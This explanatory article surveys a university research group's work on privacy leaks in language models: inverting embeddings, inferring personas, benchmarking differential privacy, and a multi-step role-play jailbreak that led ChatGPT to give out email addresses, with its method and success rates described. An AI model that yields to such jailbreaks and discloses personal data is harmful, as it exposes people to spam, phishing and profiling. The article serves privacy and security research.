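# Yangqiu Song's research group on privacy risks in large language models and the limits of defenses

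## The group and its first findings: what stored text representations reveal (2021 to early 2023)

Yangqiu Song is an associate professor of computer science at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). Since 2021, Song, Haoran Li and a changing set of collaborators have studied how language models leak personal information and how much the available defenses help. Song has worked mostly on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, and on a personal web page lists privacy, security and fairness among the issues that matter once a system reaches real applications. Song also co-directs a joint laboratory with WeBank, a Chinese online bank, whose researchers have co-authored some of the privacy papers. Li finished a doctorate under Song in 2024, with a thesis on privacy and safety in language models, and stayed on as a postdoc. The first joint privacy paper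 on Li's publication list, from 2021, presents a method for several owners to learn from their knowledge graphs together while keeping the contents private. The record of the group's views consists of research papers, a long survey and the slides of Song's talks. Nearly all the papers have several authors, usually with Li first, so their claims belong to all the authors and not only to Song.

### Two places where data can leak

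A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Many then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, specialized body of text, such as customer conversations. Another round of training, called safety alignment, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, including requests for private data. After that, the internal numbers usually stay fixed, and people use the model by typing questions, pasting in documents and connecting it to databases. Researchers call this stage inference.

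*Privacy in Large Language Models*, the group's survey (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), separates the privacy of training data from the privacy of data that a model handles in use. Training data leaks through memorization, in which a model retains specific training text and may later reproduce it. The danger is greatest when that text contains personally identifiable information (PII), such as a name paired with an email address or phone number. Data in use can leak even if the model never trained on it, because operators typically log what users type and keep it for some time.

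Operators sometimes store embeddings instead of the text itself. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a model uses to represent a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so companies keep large stores of embeddings to let search systems find relevant documents by comparing numbers. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption that such stores are inherently private because the numbers capture meaning and discard the wording. The group's first two attacks on language models challenged this assumption. Safety alignment does not prevent such attacks, because a person who has obtained the embeddings does not send the model a request that it could refuse.

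### Inferring personas from a chatbot's hidden states

In May 2022, Li, Song and Fan (2022) showed in *You Don't Know My Favorite Color* that facts about the people talking to a chatbot can be inferred from its internal numbers. The group was therefore working on leakage at inference before its 2023 study of ChatGPT. The chatbot was a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that had already been trained on Reddit comment threads. They fine-tuned it on PersonaChat, a public collection of small talk in which each speaker plays a character defined by short statements such as "I am a vegan." They then matched these statements to the lines that express them, which produced 32,147 labeled utterances and 4,332 distinct personas.

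As GPT-2 processes a line of text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The attack uses only the last layer's hidden state at the marker that ends the utterance. A simple two-layer neural network takes that hidden state and picks one of the 4,332 personas. It picked correctly 37.59% of the time, compared with 0.72% for always choosing the most common persona. With ten guesses per utterance, its success rate rose to 72.76%.

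The chatbot was trained only to predict the next word, but it also learned information about speakers, an effect the authors call overlearning. Some of the network's correct predictions are only loosely inferences, though. In the paper's sample dialogue, it identifies the persona "I am a vegan" from the hidden state of a line in which the speaker says exactly that. This is still a leak, because the attacker never sees the line, but it is closer to partly recovering the text than to deducing something the speaker held back.

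The authors' defense changes how the operator trains the chatbot. The operator builds a stand-in for the attacker, a persona classifier of its own, and trains it together with the chatbot on a combined loss (the quantity that training tries to make small):

$$L = L_f + \lambda_1 L_{kl} + \lambda_2 L_{mi}$$

Here $L_f$ is the ordinary next-word objective. The term $L_{kl}$ pushes the stand-in's predictions toward an even spread over all personas, so that a hidden state doesn't point to any one of them. The term $L_{mi}$ trains the stand-in to identify the right persona while training the chatbot to adjust its hidden states so that the stand-in fails. This approximates lowering the mutual information, or statistical dependence, between hidden state and persona. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are 10 and 1.

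A new attacker, trained against the defended chatbot, reached only 0.53% accuracy, worse than always naming the most common persona. About 82% of its answers were "My favorite color is blue", which explains the paper's title.

Li and colleagues report almost no loss of utility, meaning how well the chatbot still does its job. One measure of similarity to the human replies supports this, moving only from 0.851 to 0.850. But perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, rose by about a third, from 14.8 to 19.7. That looks like a real loss, even if the sample replies remain fluent. The protection also weakens when the attacker tries to infer only broad categories. To test this, the researchers merged the personas into eight topics, such as food, jobs and family, and withheld the data for three of them from the defender. The attacker then reached 30.26%, against 22.67%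 for always naming the most common topic and 72.37% without any defense. The researchers concede that in this setting the defense does not protect as they had wanted. One attacker they have in mind is a curious service provider, but a provider who wants to collect personas has little reason to train them out of its own chatbot.

### Rebuilding a whole sentence from its embedding

The persona attack works only for facts that the attacker has listed in advance. Li, Xu and Song (2023) removed that limit in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* by reconstructing the text itself from its embedding, a task known as embedding inversion. They were motivated by search in legal, medical or financial documents, where a client might send a service the embedding of a query to avoid disclosing the query.

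In 2020, Congzheng Song (not Yangqiu Song) and Ananth Raghunathan had already trained classifiers to recover the set of words in a sentence from its embedding. A set doesn't record order or repetition, so even a perfect recovery of "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" doesn't show who likes whom. Li, Xu and Yangqiu Song also found that these classifiers returned mostly words such as "the", "to" and "I", which reveal almost nothing.

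Their own attack treats inversion as text generation:

- The attacker collects sentences that resemble the target's and asks the embedding model for the embedding $f(x)$ of each sentence $x$.
- The attacker trains a decoder, here a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters and random starting weights, to write each sentence out from its embedding. The embedding takes the place of the first token's representation, after one extra layer has adjusted its size if necessary.
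- Given an embedding whose text is unknown, the decoder writes a sentence word by word until it produces an end marker.

Training minimizes

$$-\sum_i \log \Pr(w_i \mid f(x), w_0, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

so each word $w_i$ depends on the embedding and on the words before it. This dependence is what restores word order. The training took around seven hours on two consumer graphics cards.

The authors attacked five embedding models on two datasets, PersonaChat and QNLI, the latter drawn from Wikipedia. The table gives the range across the models. F1 combines the share of recovered words that are correct with the share of original words recovered. The right-hand columns give the share of named entities (people, places, dates and the like) recovered.

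| Attack | F1, PersonaChat | F1, Wikipedia | Named entities, PersonaChat | Named entities, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, each word separately | 23–37% | 6–27% | under 1% | about 1% or less |
| Classifier, set of words | 36–41% | 30–34% | under 1% | 2–3% |
| Generative decoder | 53–63% | 34–37% | 28–56% | 15–18% |

In one PersonaChat example, the speaker mentions plants, hiking and environmental activism. Given the embedding from Sentence-T5, a Google model, the decoder generated text that described the speaker as an environmentalist and included "I love plants and have a love for hiking." The older classifiers returned almost only function words and punctuation for the same sentence. About 10% of the PersonaChat reconstructions matched the original word for word, and a larger decoder reached 24% on Sentence-T5 embeddings.

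On the Wikipedia sentences, exact matches stayed below 1%. For one question about the population of Fresno in 2010, the reconstructions usually had the year right and asked about "the city", but seven out of ten missed the name Fresno. An attacker can therefore learn a lot about a text's topic with this method but will often fail to recover the names in it, at least when the subject matter is specialized. The results also depend on the amount of training text. On a set of film-review sentences with about 67,000 training examples, the decoder mostly repeated stop words and did worse than the older set-of-words classifier.

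Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam reran the experiments in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*. Their scores for the generative attack were within about 1–2% of the originals, but the older methods did much better than in the 2023 paper. The set-of-words classifier reached an F1 of 50–57% on PersonaChat and beat the generative attack by around two points on the Wikipedia sentences, so the claim that generation wins even on word-level scores holds only in part. The team did reproduce the more important result, with the generative attack recovering 26–51% of the named entities in PersonaChat and the older methods recovering fewer than 2%.

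Tragoudaras and colleagues also looked for traces of training data in the embeddings. They masked the names in sentences from the embedding models' training data, embedded the masked sentences, and compared the likelihoods the decoder assigned to the true names and to plausible substitutes. The true names scored 25–34% better than the substitutes when the decoder had the embedding, but the gap nearly vanished when it didn't. They took this as a sign that embeddings carry memorized training data. The result is suggestive, but most of the gap comes from the substitutes becoming less likely, and the experiment did not extract any names.

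### What the attacker must have, and how that has changed

Both attacks require substantial access and suitable data. The attacker must obtain the target's hidden states or embeddings through a breach, an interception or a position inside the service. They must also be able to run their own texts through the same model, though they don't need to see its internal parameters. For training data, the 2022 attack needs dialogues with persona labels, and the 2023 attack needs text that resembles the target's. In the main experiments, the attacker's data came from the same dataset as the test sentences, which favors the attacker. In their survey, Li and colleagues classify both as attacks with extra information and question how realistic such attacks are.

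Later research has relaxed several of these requirements and improved the results. Within months of the group's paper, John Morris and colleagues published vec2text, which guesses the text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the guess over several rounds. In its best setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) still describes the group's attack and vec2text as among the more advanced ones. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that only needs to query the target's embedding model and requires no training or leaked pairs of text and embedding.

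Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed the need for even query access to the unknown model. Their method learns to translate that model's embeddings into the space of a known one, using unpaired samples from each. They could extract information such as the topic of an email from the translated embeddings. For many pairs of models, the translation was much less reliable on medical records than on everyday text. The extracted information is usually the gist of the text, not its wording.

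Hidden states can reveal the exact input text as well as personas. Li, Xu and Song had noted that a sentence embedding usually pools the numbers for all tokens into one list, so different sentences can in principle share an embedding, which makes perfect inversion impossible. The full set of hidden states keeps a separate list for each token, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that, under conditions that GPT-2 meets, each set comes from exactly one input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) uses this property to rebuild GPT-2 prompts exactly, token by token. The method needs the hidden states at every position, whereas the persona attack used only one.

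Commercial embedding services are also exposed. In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text against current services and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 31.6% and 18.5% from a Mistral model. The health prompts were short questions, not patient records, and stock phrasing such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to guess. They did not separately measure the recovery of names and numbers, where the group's own attack had been weakest.

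## Getting personal data out of ChatGPT and New Bing despite safety training (2023)

The attacks on hidden states and embeddings require access to a model's internal numbers. In April 2023, the group turned to attackers who can only type questions and read the answers. In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked whether models with safety alignment still leak personal data as older models did. Most earlier studies had used versions of GPT-2, which had no safety alignment. ChatGPT, a later and far larger OpenAI model, had been safety-aligned, and outsiders could not inspect its training data.

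The researchers describe their attack as training data extraction, which means recovering memorized training text by querying a model. The attacker looks for a prompt $p$ that makes the model $f$ return a private string $s$ from its training data, so that $f(p) = s$. A correct answer counts as extraction only if the model memorized the string during training, and the main doubt about the study's results is whether they meet this condition.

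### Data, queries and scoring

The researchers needed personal data that was probably in ChatGPT's training data. They took most of it from the Enron Email Dataset, a public collection of about half a million emails from around 150 employees of Enron, a US energy company. Several popular websites host copies. The researchers selected 88 common email addresses at Enron's domain, 100 uncommon addresses at other domains, and 300 phone numbers from the dataset. They also collected 50 email addresses and 50 phone numbers of computer science professors from university web pages, which they considered the more realistic test.

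They compared three kinds of query:

- A direct question names the person and asks for the address or number.
- A single jailbreak comes before the same question. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, and this one was a role-play text then circulating on Reddit.
- The multi-step version places the role-play inside an invented conversation history, in which ChatGPT appears to have accepted it already, and then invites a guess. The authors took the idea from chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's reasoning by splitting a problem into steps.

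The researchers refined the multi-step version by collecting five answers and either taking the most frequent one or asking ChatGPT to choose among them.

For each kind of query, the researchers counted how many responses contained an address and how many addresses were correct. They also recorded how often at least one of five attempts succeeded. Phone numbers were harder, so they gave partial credit when six or more consecutive digits matched.

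### Results for ChatGPT

The table shows how many addresses ChatGPT gave and how many of those were correct, using the March 2023 version of the model.

| Query | Common Enron addresses (88) | Uncommon addresses (100) | University staff addresses (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0 given, 0 correct | 1 given, 0 correct | 1 given, 0 correct |
| Single jailbreak | 46 given, 26 correct | 50 given, 0 correct | 10 given, 2 correct |
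| Multi-step jailbreak | 85 given, 37 correct | 97 given, 0 correct | 48 given, 2 correct |
| Multi-step with majority vote | 83 given, 52 correct | 98 given, 0 correct | 44 given, 2 correct |

On the common Enron addresses, accuracy rose from 0% with direct questions to about 30% with a single jailbreak and 59% with a multi-step jailbreak and voting. The paper states that earlier attacks with direct questions cannot extract anything from ChatGPT. This is a slight overstatement, because at least one of five direct attempts gave the right address for about 8% of the common Enron names.

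The attacks were less successful on university addresses. The multi-step version clearly weakened ChatGPT's refusals, raising the number of addresses given from 10 to 48, but the number of correct ones stayed at two. With five attempts per person, both kinds of jailbreak produced the right address at least once for 14% of the staff.

No query produced a complete phone number. In the best partial result for university staff, 16 of 50 numbers had at least six matching digits. Those digits were usually the area code and exchange code, so the matches may mostly reflect where a person works.

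Li and colleagues also tested three small open models with safety training. Direct questions again produced no correct answers. The multi-step version extracted 8 of the 88 common Enron addresses from Llama-2-7b-chat, 3 from Vicuna-7b and none from Guanaco-7b, plus one staff address from each. They conclude that their method applies to most current language models. It made these models answer more often but extracted little real data.

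### Guessing an address or remembering it

Most Enron email addresses followed a template of first name, dot, last name and company domain, so a person or language model that knows the template can work out an address from a name. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when a model gets these addresses right, it has not necessarily memorized the records, nor does it necessarily tend to leak them when jailbroken.

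The comparison between common and uncommon addresses can't show whether ChatGPT memorized addresses or guessed them. ChatGPT may have failed on the uncommon ones because they appeared less often in its training data, which would suggest memorization. But these addresses also didn't use Enron's domain or follow its template, so pure guessing would produce the same pattern. Applying the template to all 88 names and counting the matches would have been a simple control, but the paper reports no such baseline.

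The paper treats the gain from majority voting as further evidence of memorization. This doesn't follow, since a model guessing from a template would also produce that format most often. Phone numbers are a better test because nobody can derive one from a name, and ChatGPT got none right.

The best evidence that ChatGPT memorized training data comes from a side experiment on whole emails. The researchers gave ChatGPT the sender, recipient, date, subject and identification number of 50 emails and asked for the text. The multi-step version recovered about 12% of the words on average, hardly more than direct questions did, and the researchers conclude that ChatGPT defends well against such requests. But it reproduced one three-paragraph email, about business meetings and a possible trip to Austin, verbatim. No template could generate that text, so ChatGPT had almost certainly been trained on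 at least some of the Enron emails. It reproduced another, shorter email nearly word for word but left out the sentence containing a colleague's phone number.

The study therefore shows that ChatGPT had memorized some Enron text, but not that any particular address came from memory. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later provided much stronger evidence that ChatGPT had memorized training data, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They used a different attack that pushed ChatGPT out of its usual conversational style and made it emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. They concluded that the alignment techniques of the time did not eliminate memorization.

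Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, turned the template objection into a measurement. For each prompt $p$ and target $s$, such as an email address, they computed how much of the target the prompt already gives away:

$$c(s, p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}$$

They then counted successes only where this overlap was low. Their models, with up to 13 billion parameters, had trained on a public dataset, so the researchers could check what it contained. When they gave the largest model the 100 tokens that preceded an email address in its training data, it completed about 1% of the addresses. The average overlap was 0.90 for these successes and 0.50 for the failures. The success rate was close to zero when the overlap was below 0.5.

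When they instead prompted the models with a name, as in the ChatGPT study, the success rate fell to well under 0.1%. About 80% of the recovered addresses were at Gmail and closely resembled the person's name. The models could also produce correct addresses that had never appeared in their training data, which is hard to explain except as guessing.

These findings make it likely that many of the 52 correct Enron addresses were guesses. They don't prove it, because Luo and colleagues did not test ChatGPT and their models were probably much smaller. Size may matter, since *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models can reveal more personal data even before fine-tuning. A correct guess can still expose the person to spam or phishing, but the model gives an attacker little help if they could have guessed the address without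 it.

### New Bing and the effect of search

In early 2023, Microsoft connected a version of ChatGPT to its search engine and called the combination New Bing. The group tested it between March 20 and May 10 by entering queries by hand on its web page. They did not need a jailbreak because New Bing usually answered direct questions about personal data.

Given a name and an institution, New Bing returned the correct email address for 47 of the 50 university staff and the correct phone number for 24. ChatGPT on its own had returned two correct addresses and no correct phone numbers for the same group. New Bing also found 17 of 20 common Enron addresses but only 3 of 20 uncommon ones. An attacker could get addresses without knowing any names. When the researchers asked for examples of people and addresses at a given organization, 14 of 21 university addresses and all 21 Enron addresses were correct,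 although repeated and incorrect entries became more frequent as they asked for more.

Li and colleagues attribute most of these results to search, since New Bing cited much the same pages as ordinary Bing. The template objection is therefore largely irrelevant for the university staff, whose addresses New Bing could read from their own web pages. For the same reason, these results are not training data extraction, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the information was already public.

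The researchers worry that New Bing makes personal data much easier to collect. One professor had written "[at]" in place of the @ sign in an email address to prevent automated collection, and New Bing converted the address back on request. Some of the addresses it returned were personal ones outside the university. A simple script could repeat such requests for thousands of people.

The authors also worried that a model with search could combine unrelated sources into a profile of one person, even when each source is anonymous. They cited research by others showing that New York City's anonymized taxi records could reveal where celebrities live and how much they tip. They did not test this kind of profiling on New Bing and left it for future work.

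### Is refusing at odds with following instructions?

The group argues that safety training stops direct requests for personal data but not indirect ones. Its results for ChatGPT in early 2023 support this well, regardless of how many answers were guesses. ChatGPT gave no addresses for the 88 common Enron names when asked directly, but gave 85 when asked indirectly. Refusals can still depend on wording when the data is in the prompt instead of the model's memory. In an experiment in *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), changing one sentence about the recipient turned a full refusal into full disclosure of a patient's details.

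Li and colleagues also argue that the weakness is built into how developers train these models. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a request to play a role is an instruction, so in their view, teaching a model to resist role-play jailbreaks contradicts the rest of its training. They report no experiment testing this argument.

Making a model harder to jailbreak is clearly in tension with having it answer harmless requests, but calling this a contradiction seems too strong. In OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers on a standard set of jailbreaks 89% of the time, and the newer o1 did so 99% of the time. On a separate test of harmless questions that touch on safety topics, o1 also refused less often than GPT-4o. Developers can evidently make a model more resistant to jailbreaks without making it refuse more harmless requests, at least on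 their own tests.

Still, the same document reports that outside testers used role-playing and other tactics to get past some refusals by deep research, a tool that searches the web over many steps. In a later paper from Song's group, *Into the Gray Zone*, Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported attack success rates above 93% on seven frontier models, though these rates were for harmful requests in general, not for personal data.

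### Proposed defenses

The 2023 paper suggests that developers remove or anonymize personal data before training. Once a model is in service, it suggests running a separate program to detect the intent behind each prompt and reject harmful prompts, and checking each answer for private information before showing it. The paper advises individuals not to post information they want to keep private, to restrict who can see what they do post, and to use different names on different platforms. It adds that European and Californian privacy law gives people at least the right to opt out of data collection they were not told about.

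The authors tested none of these measures, but OpenAI has since adopted a version of the first. OpenAI (2025) describes Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and masks personal information in training data. The company designed it to distinguish an official business address from a private person's contact details, so it may well leave professional details like those in the university test untouched.

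Cleaning the training data also doesn't stop a model from looking people up on the web. The advice to individuals also falls short, because employers publish many of these pages and students need to be able to reach their professors.

### How far the results hold for later models

For models without search, the risk now looks smaller than the headline figure of 59% suggests. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked several models about 30 consenting computer science researchers, giving only each person's name and main affiliation. Without search, four of the five models gave no correct facts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 7% of the time. Refusals alone don't explain this, because DeepSeek V3 never refused and GPT-4o refused only 10% of the requests, yet neither got anything right. The models apparently had little information about these people to reveal. However,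 the team used ordinary requests, so a determined attacker might still extract more.

Later evidence gives more support to the warning about search. When Chen and colleagues turned search on, refusals fell to zero for every model they tested that way. With search, about 71% of the facts GPT-4o gave were correct, and 92% when it could also reason at length. Most of the other models stayed below 10%, so search alone does not ensure correct answers.

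The team also built a search agent to test the profiling risk raised in the 2023 paper. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and cost under $3 per person. It found about 96 facts per person with 93% accuracy, while human experts found about 15. The team tested it on researchers as a worst case because they leave unusually many traces online, so the figures for most people would probably be lower.

OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that scattered facts about a person can add up to an unexpectedly complete picture, and that deep research makes them easier to assemble. The company responded with more refusal training, a blocklist and monitoring for abuse. In its own tests, the released version followed its personal data policy in 96–98% of cases, compared with 69–78% for a version it calls "rails free". These results don't necessarily conflict with the lack of refusals that Chen's team found,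 since the policy's main example is a private person's home address, whereas much of what researchers put online is professional.

Chatbots also expose personal data when nobody is attacking them. In May 2026, a reporter wrote in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* that ChatGPT had returned a real phone number and address, both out of date. In November, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported that a Spanish engineer had received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his number as belonging to pharmacies and other businesses. Experts were still investigating the source of the error.

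## Differential privacy and other defenses: why the group finds them insufficient (2023 to 2024)

The defenses the group suggested after its ChatGPT study were untested. Later in 2023, it turned to differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much one record can change an algorithm's output. Developers achieve this limit by adding random noise. The group measured how well DP protects language models and how much it reduces their usefulness. It concluded that DP protects fine-tuning data but often makes the model much less useful, and that it does not protect data people later give the model.

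### What differential privacy guarantees

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ in a single record, and let $M$ be a training algorithm that involves some randomness. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited factor. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ sets that factor, and smaller values mean stronger protection. $\delta$ allows the probability to exceed this limit by a small amount, often around one in 100,000.

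The guarantee directly limits membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Suppose $\delta = 0$ and an attacker starts out 50% certain that a record was used, which is odds of 1 to 1. Whatever the attacker then observes is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the record as without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds can rise to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1, so the attacker's certainty can reach at most

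$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Under differential privacy, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data can become at most 73% sure at $\varepsilon = 1$, 88% at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 99.97% at $\varepsilon = 8$. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$, but 97% at $\varepsilon = 8$. These are upper limits for the best possible attack, and real attacks may do far worse. Still, the guarantee by itself rules out very little at $\varepsilon = 8$, a common choice in research.

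The guarantee also applies to one record at a time. If someone's phone number appears in ten records, the factor for all ten together is $e^{10\varepsilon}$, which is about 22,000 even at $\varepsilon = 1$.

### How training adds the noise

In ordinary training, the computer works out a gradient for each example: a list of small changes to the model's internal numbers that would improve its prediction. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples and adjusts the model accordingly. The usual private version, called DP-SGD, changes this procedure:

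- It computes the gradient of each example in a random batch separately.
- It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit $C$ to exactly that length. No single example can then push the model further than $C$.
- It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise, in proportion to $C$, to hide what any one example contributed.
- It keeps account of the privacy budget, because every update reveals a little more about the data.

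Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, write the resulting update as

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} \text{Clip}(\nabla \mathcal{L}_i, C) + \bar{z}, \qquad \bar{z} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \frac{C^2\sigma^2}{B^2} I_p\right),$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\nabla \mathcal{L}_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, $p$ is the number of internal numbers being trained and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. (The first author is Xuechen Li of Stanford, not Haoran Li.)

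The noise reduces utility because it pushes the model in random directions. Its length is roughly $C\sigma\sqrt{p}/B$, while the averaged gradient's length is at most $C$. With $p$ = 100 million parameters and a batch of $B$ = 1,024 examples, the noise is about $10\sigma$ times as long as the largest possible gradient. Larger batches reduce the noise but require more computing. Clipping also reduces utility by limiting how much the model can learn from any one unusual example.

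### What the group measured in PrivLM-Bench

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *PrivLM-Bench*, objected to reporting $\varepsilon$ as if it fully described a model's privacy. Researchers use several variants of DP, so equal values of $\varepsilon$ can mean different things. The number usually covers only the fine-tuning data. It is also calculated for an attacker who can manipulate the whole dataset, which few real attackers can do. The group proposed attacking the models and comparing the results instead, and published the benchmark at the ACL conference in 2024.

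The researchers took models already trained on public text and fine-tuned them on data that stood in for private records. The models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and FLAN-T5, with 110 million to 3 billion parameters. The data came from three standard language tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The researchers used 60% of the training data for fine-tuning and gave the attacker the rest.

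They compared four tuning methods, with and without DP at $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. Full fine-tuning adjusts the whole model. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and learns 15 artificial tokens to place before each input, while prefix tuning adds learned vectors at every layer. Infilling also adjusts the whole model but presents each task as filling in a blank.

The table shows accuracy on MNLI after full fine-tuning. The task has three possible answers, so guessing gets about a third right.

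| Model | Without DP | With DP |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90.1% | 83.5% |
| T5-base | 86.3% | 78.5% |
| BERT-large | 85.3% | 71.9% |
| T5-large | 89.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.9% | 47.7% |

Li and colleagues estimate the typical loss from full fine-tuning at around 10 points, but the losses in the table range from 7 to 35. Prompt and prefix tuning usually did worse. The main exception was the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, whose accuracy fell from 87.9% to 83.5% with private prefix tuning.

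The researchers then ran three attacks. For data extraction, they added 252 invented secrets, such as email addresses, phone numbers and passwords, to the tuning data and repeated each between 10 and 400 times. They counted a secret as exposed if the model assigned it a higher probability than every similar secret they had left out. This test is easier to meet than one that requires the model to write the secret unprompted.

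The membership inference attack used LiRA, which compares a model's score for a record with the scores from other models that were or were not trained on it. The table gives the chance that this attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so 50% is no better than guessing. The third attack was the group's own embedding inversion method, which tries to recover texts that the tuned model receives in use. The table shows MNLI results for fully fine-tuned GPT-2 models, first without DP and then with it.

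| Model | Planted secrets exposed | Membership inference | Embedding inversion (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 91% → 15% | 54% → 51% | 37% → 37% |
| GPT-2 large | 98% → 30% | 61% → 52% | 41% → 41% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% → 49% | 73% → 52% | 41% → 42% |

Differential privacy (DP) reduced membership inference almost to guessing. On QNLI, with a 1% false positive rate, the attack identified 9.3% of the training records of an ordinary RoBERTa-large model and 1.0% of those of a model trained with DP. The theoretical ceiling on this share at $\varepsilon = 8$ is almost 100%.

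DP was less effective for the planted secrets, and about half remained exposed in the largest GPT-2. Li and colleagues conclude that frequently repeated secrets need more noise. This is expected, since DP by definition guarantees little for a secret that appears in dozens of records. Personal details on the web often appear on several pages, so the problem also exists outside the experiment.

Embedding inversion worked equally well with and without DP. DP-SGD adds noise to the updates during training, not to the texts that people enter afterwards. The researchers give the example of a hospital that releases a model tuned with DP to serve patients, where the guarantee covers the records used for tuning but not what the next patient types. They conclude that developers need separate measures for inference-time privacy, the protection of data that a model receives, retrieves or deduces while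 in use. This is probably the benchmark's best-supported finding, because it follows from how DP-SGD works as well as from the results.

### How much usefulness DP has to cost

The group posted its survey of the field in October 2023 and later expanded it to cover more than 200 papers. In the expanded version, the group concedes that a few researchers had used careful tuning to bring private models close to ordinary ones on some classification tasks, but maintains that most private models became much worse on complicated tasks.

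The earlier work suggests that PrivLM-Bench overstates how much differential privacy reduces performance on simple tasks. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021) reported 87.8% on MNLI with RoBERTa-large at $\varepsilon = 6.7$, which is 4 points better than the group's result, with a slightly stronger privacy guarantee. With the smaller RoBERTa-base, it reported 83.5%, against the group's 76.5%.

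Training settings probably explain part of the difference. Xuechen Li and colleagues found that, depending on these settings, private training could produce anything from nearly useless to nearly state-of-the-art results, and that it needs larger batches and higher learning rates (bigger steps per update) than ordinary fine-tuning. PrivLM-Bench trained every fully fine-tuned model on 60% of the data with the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes. Uniform settings simplify comparison but can greatly worsen some models' results. This seems to have happened to T5-large, which did far worse under private training than the smaller T5-base, since both of the 2021 teams found that larger models performed better with DP.

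For harder tasks, recent evidence mostly supports the group. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. They had it write articles on the same topics and checked the claims. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct without DP, 33.8% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%, so at the group's setting of $\varepsilon = 8$ the private model had apparently learned almost nothing about these topics. On science articles, DP lowered accuracy by less than 3 points.

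The same researchers taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and varied how often each one appeared. At $\varepsilon = 30$, the model learned a fact only if it appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. At $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, it learned none of them. DP can't distinguish a private detail from a useful but rare fact, so it suppresses both. The private models also often had lower perplexity than ordinary ones while producing more false claims, so perplexity, a standard measure of utility, can fail to reflect this loss of factual accuracy.

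PrivLM-Bench also left out the original training data, which it treated as public. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) warn in *VaultGemma* that this approach may create a false sense of security, because a model may have memorized personal information before private fine-tuning begins. The group's attack on ChatGPT targeted this kind of data.

VaultGemma is a Google model with 1 billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start at $\varepsilon \le 2$. The developers gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some. To keep the noise added by differential privacy manageable, they trained on batches of about 518,000 text sequences, using 2,048 specialized chips.

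The guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the developers count repeated copies separately. An address that appears on many pages therefore gets weaker protection than $\varepsilon \le 2$.

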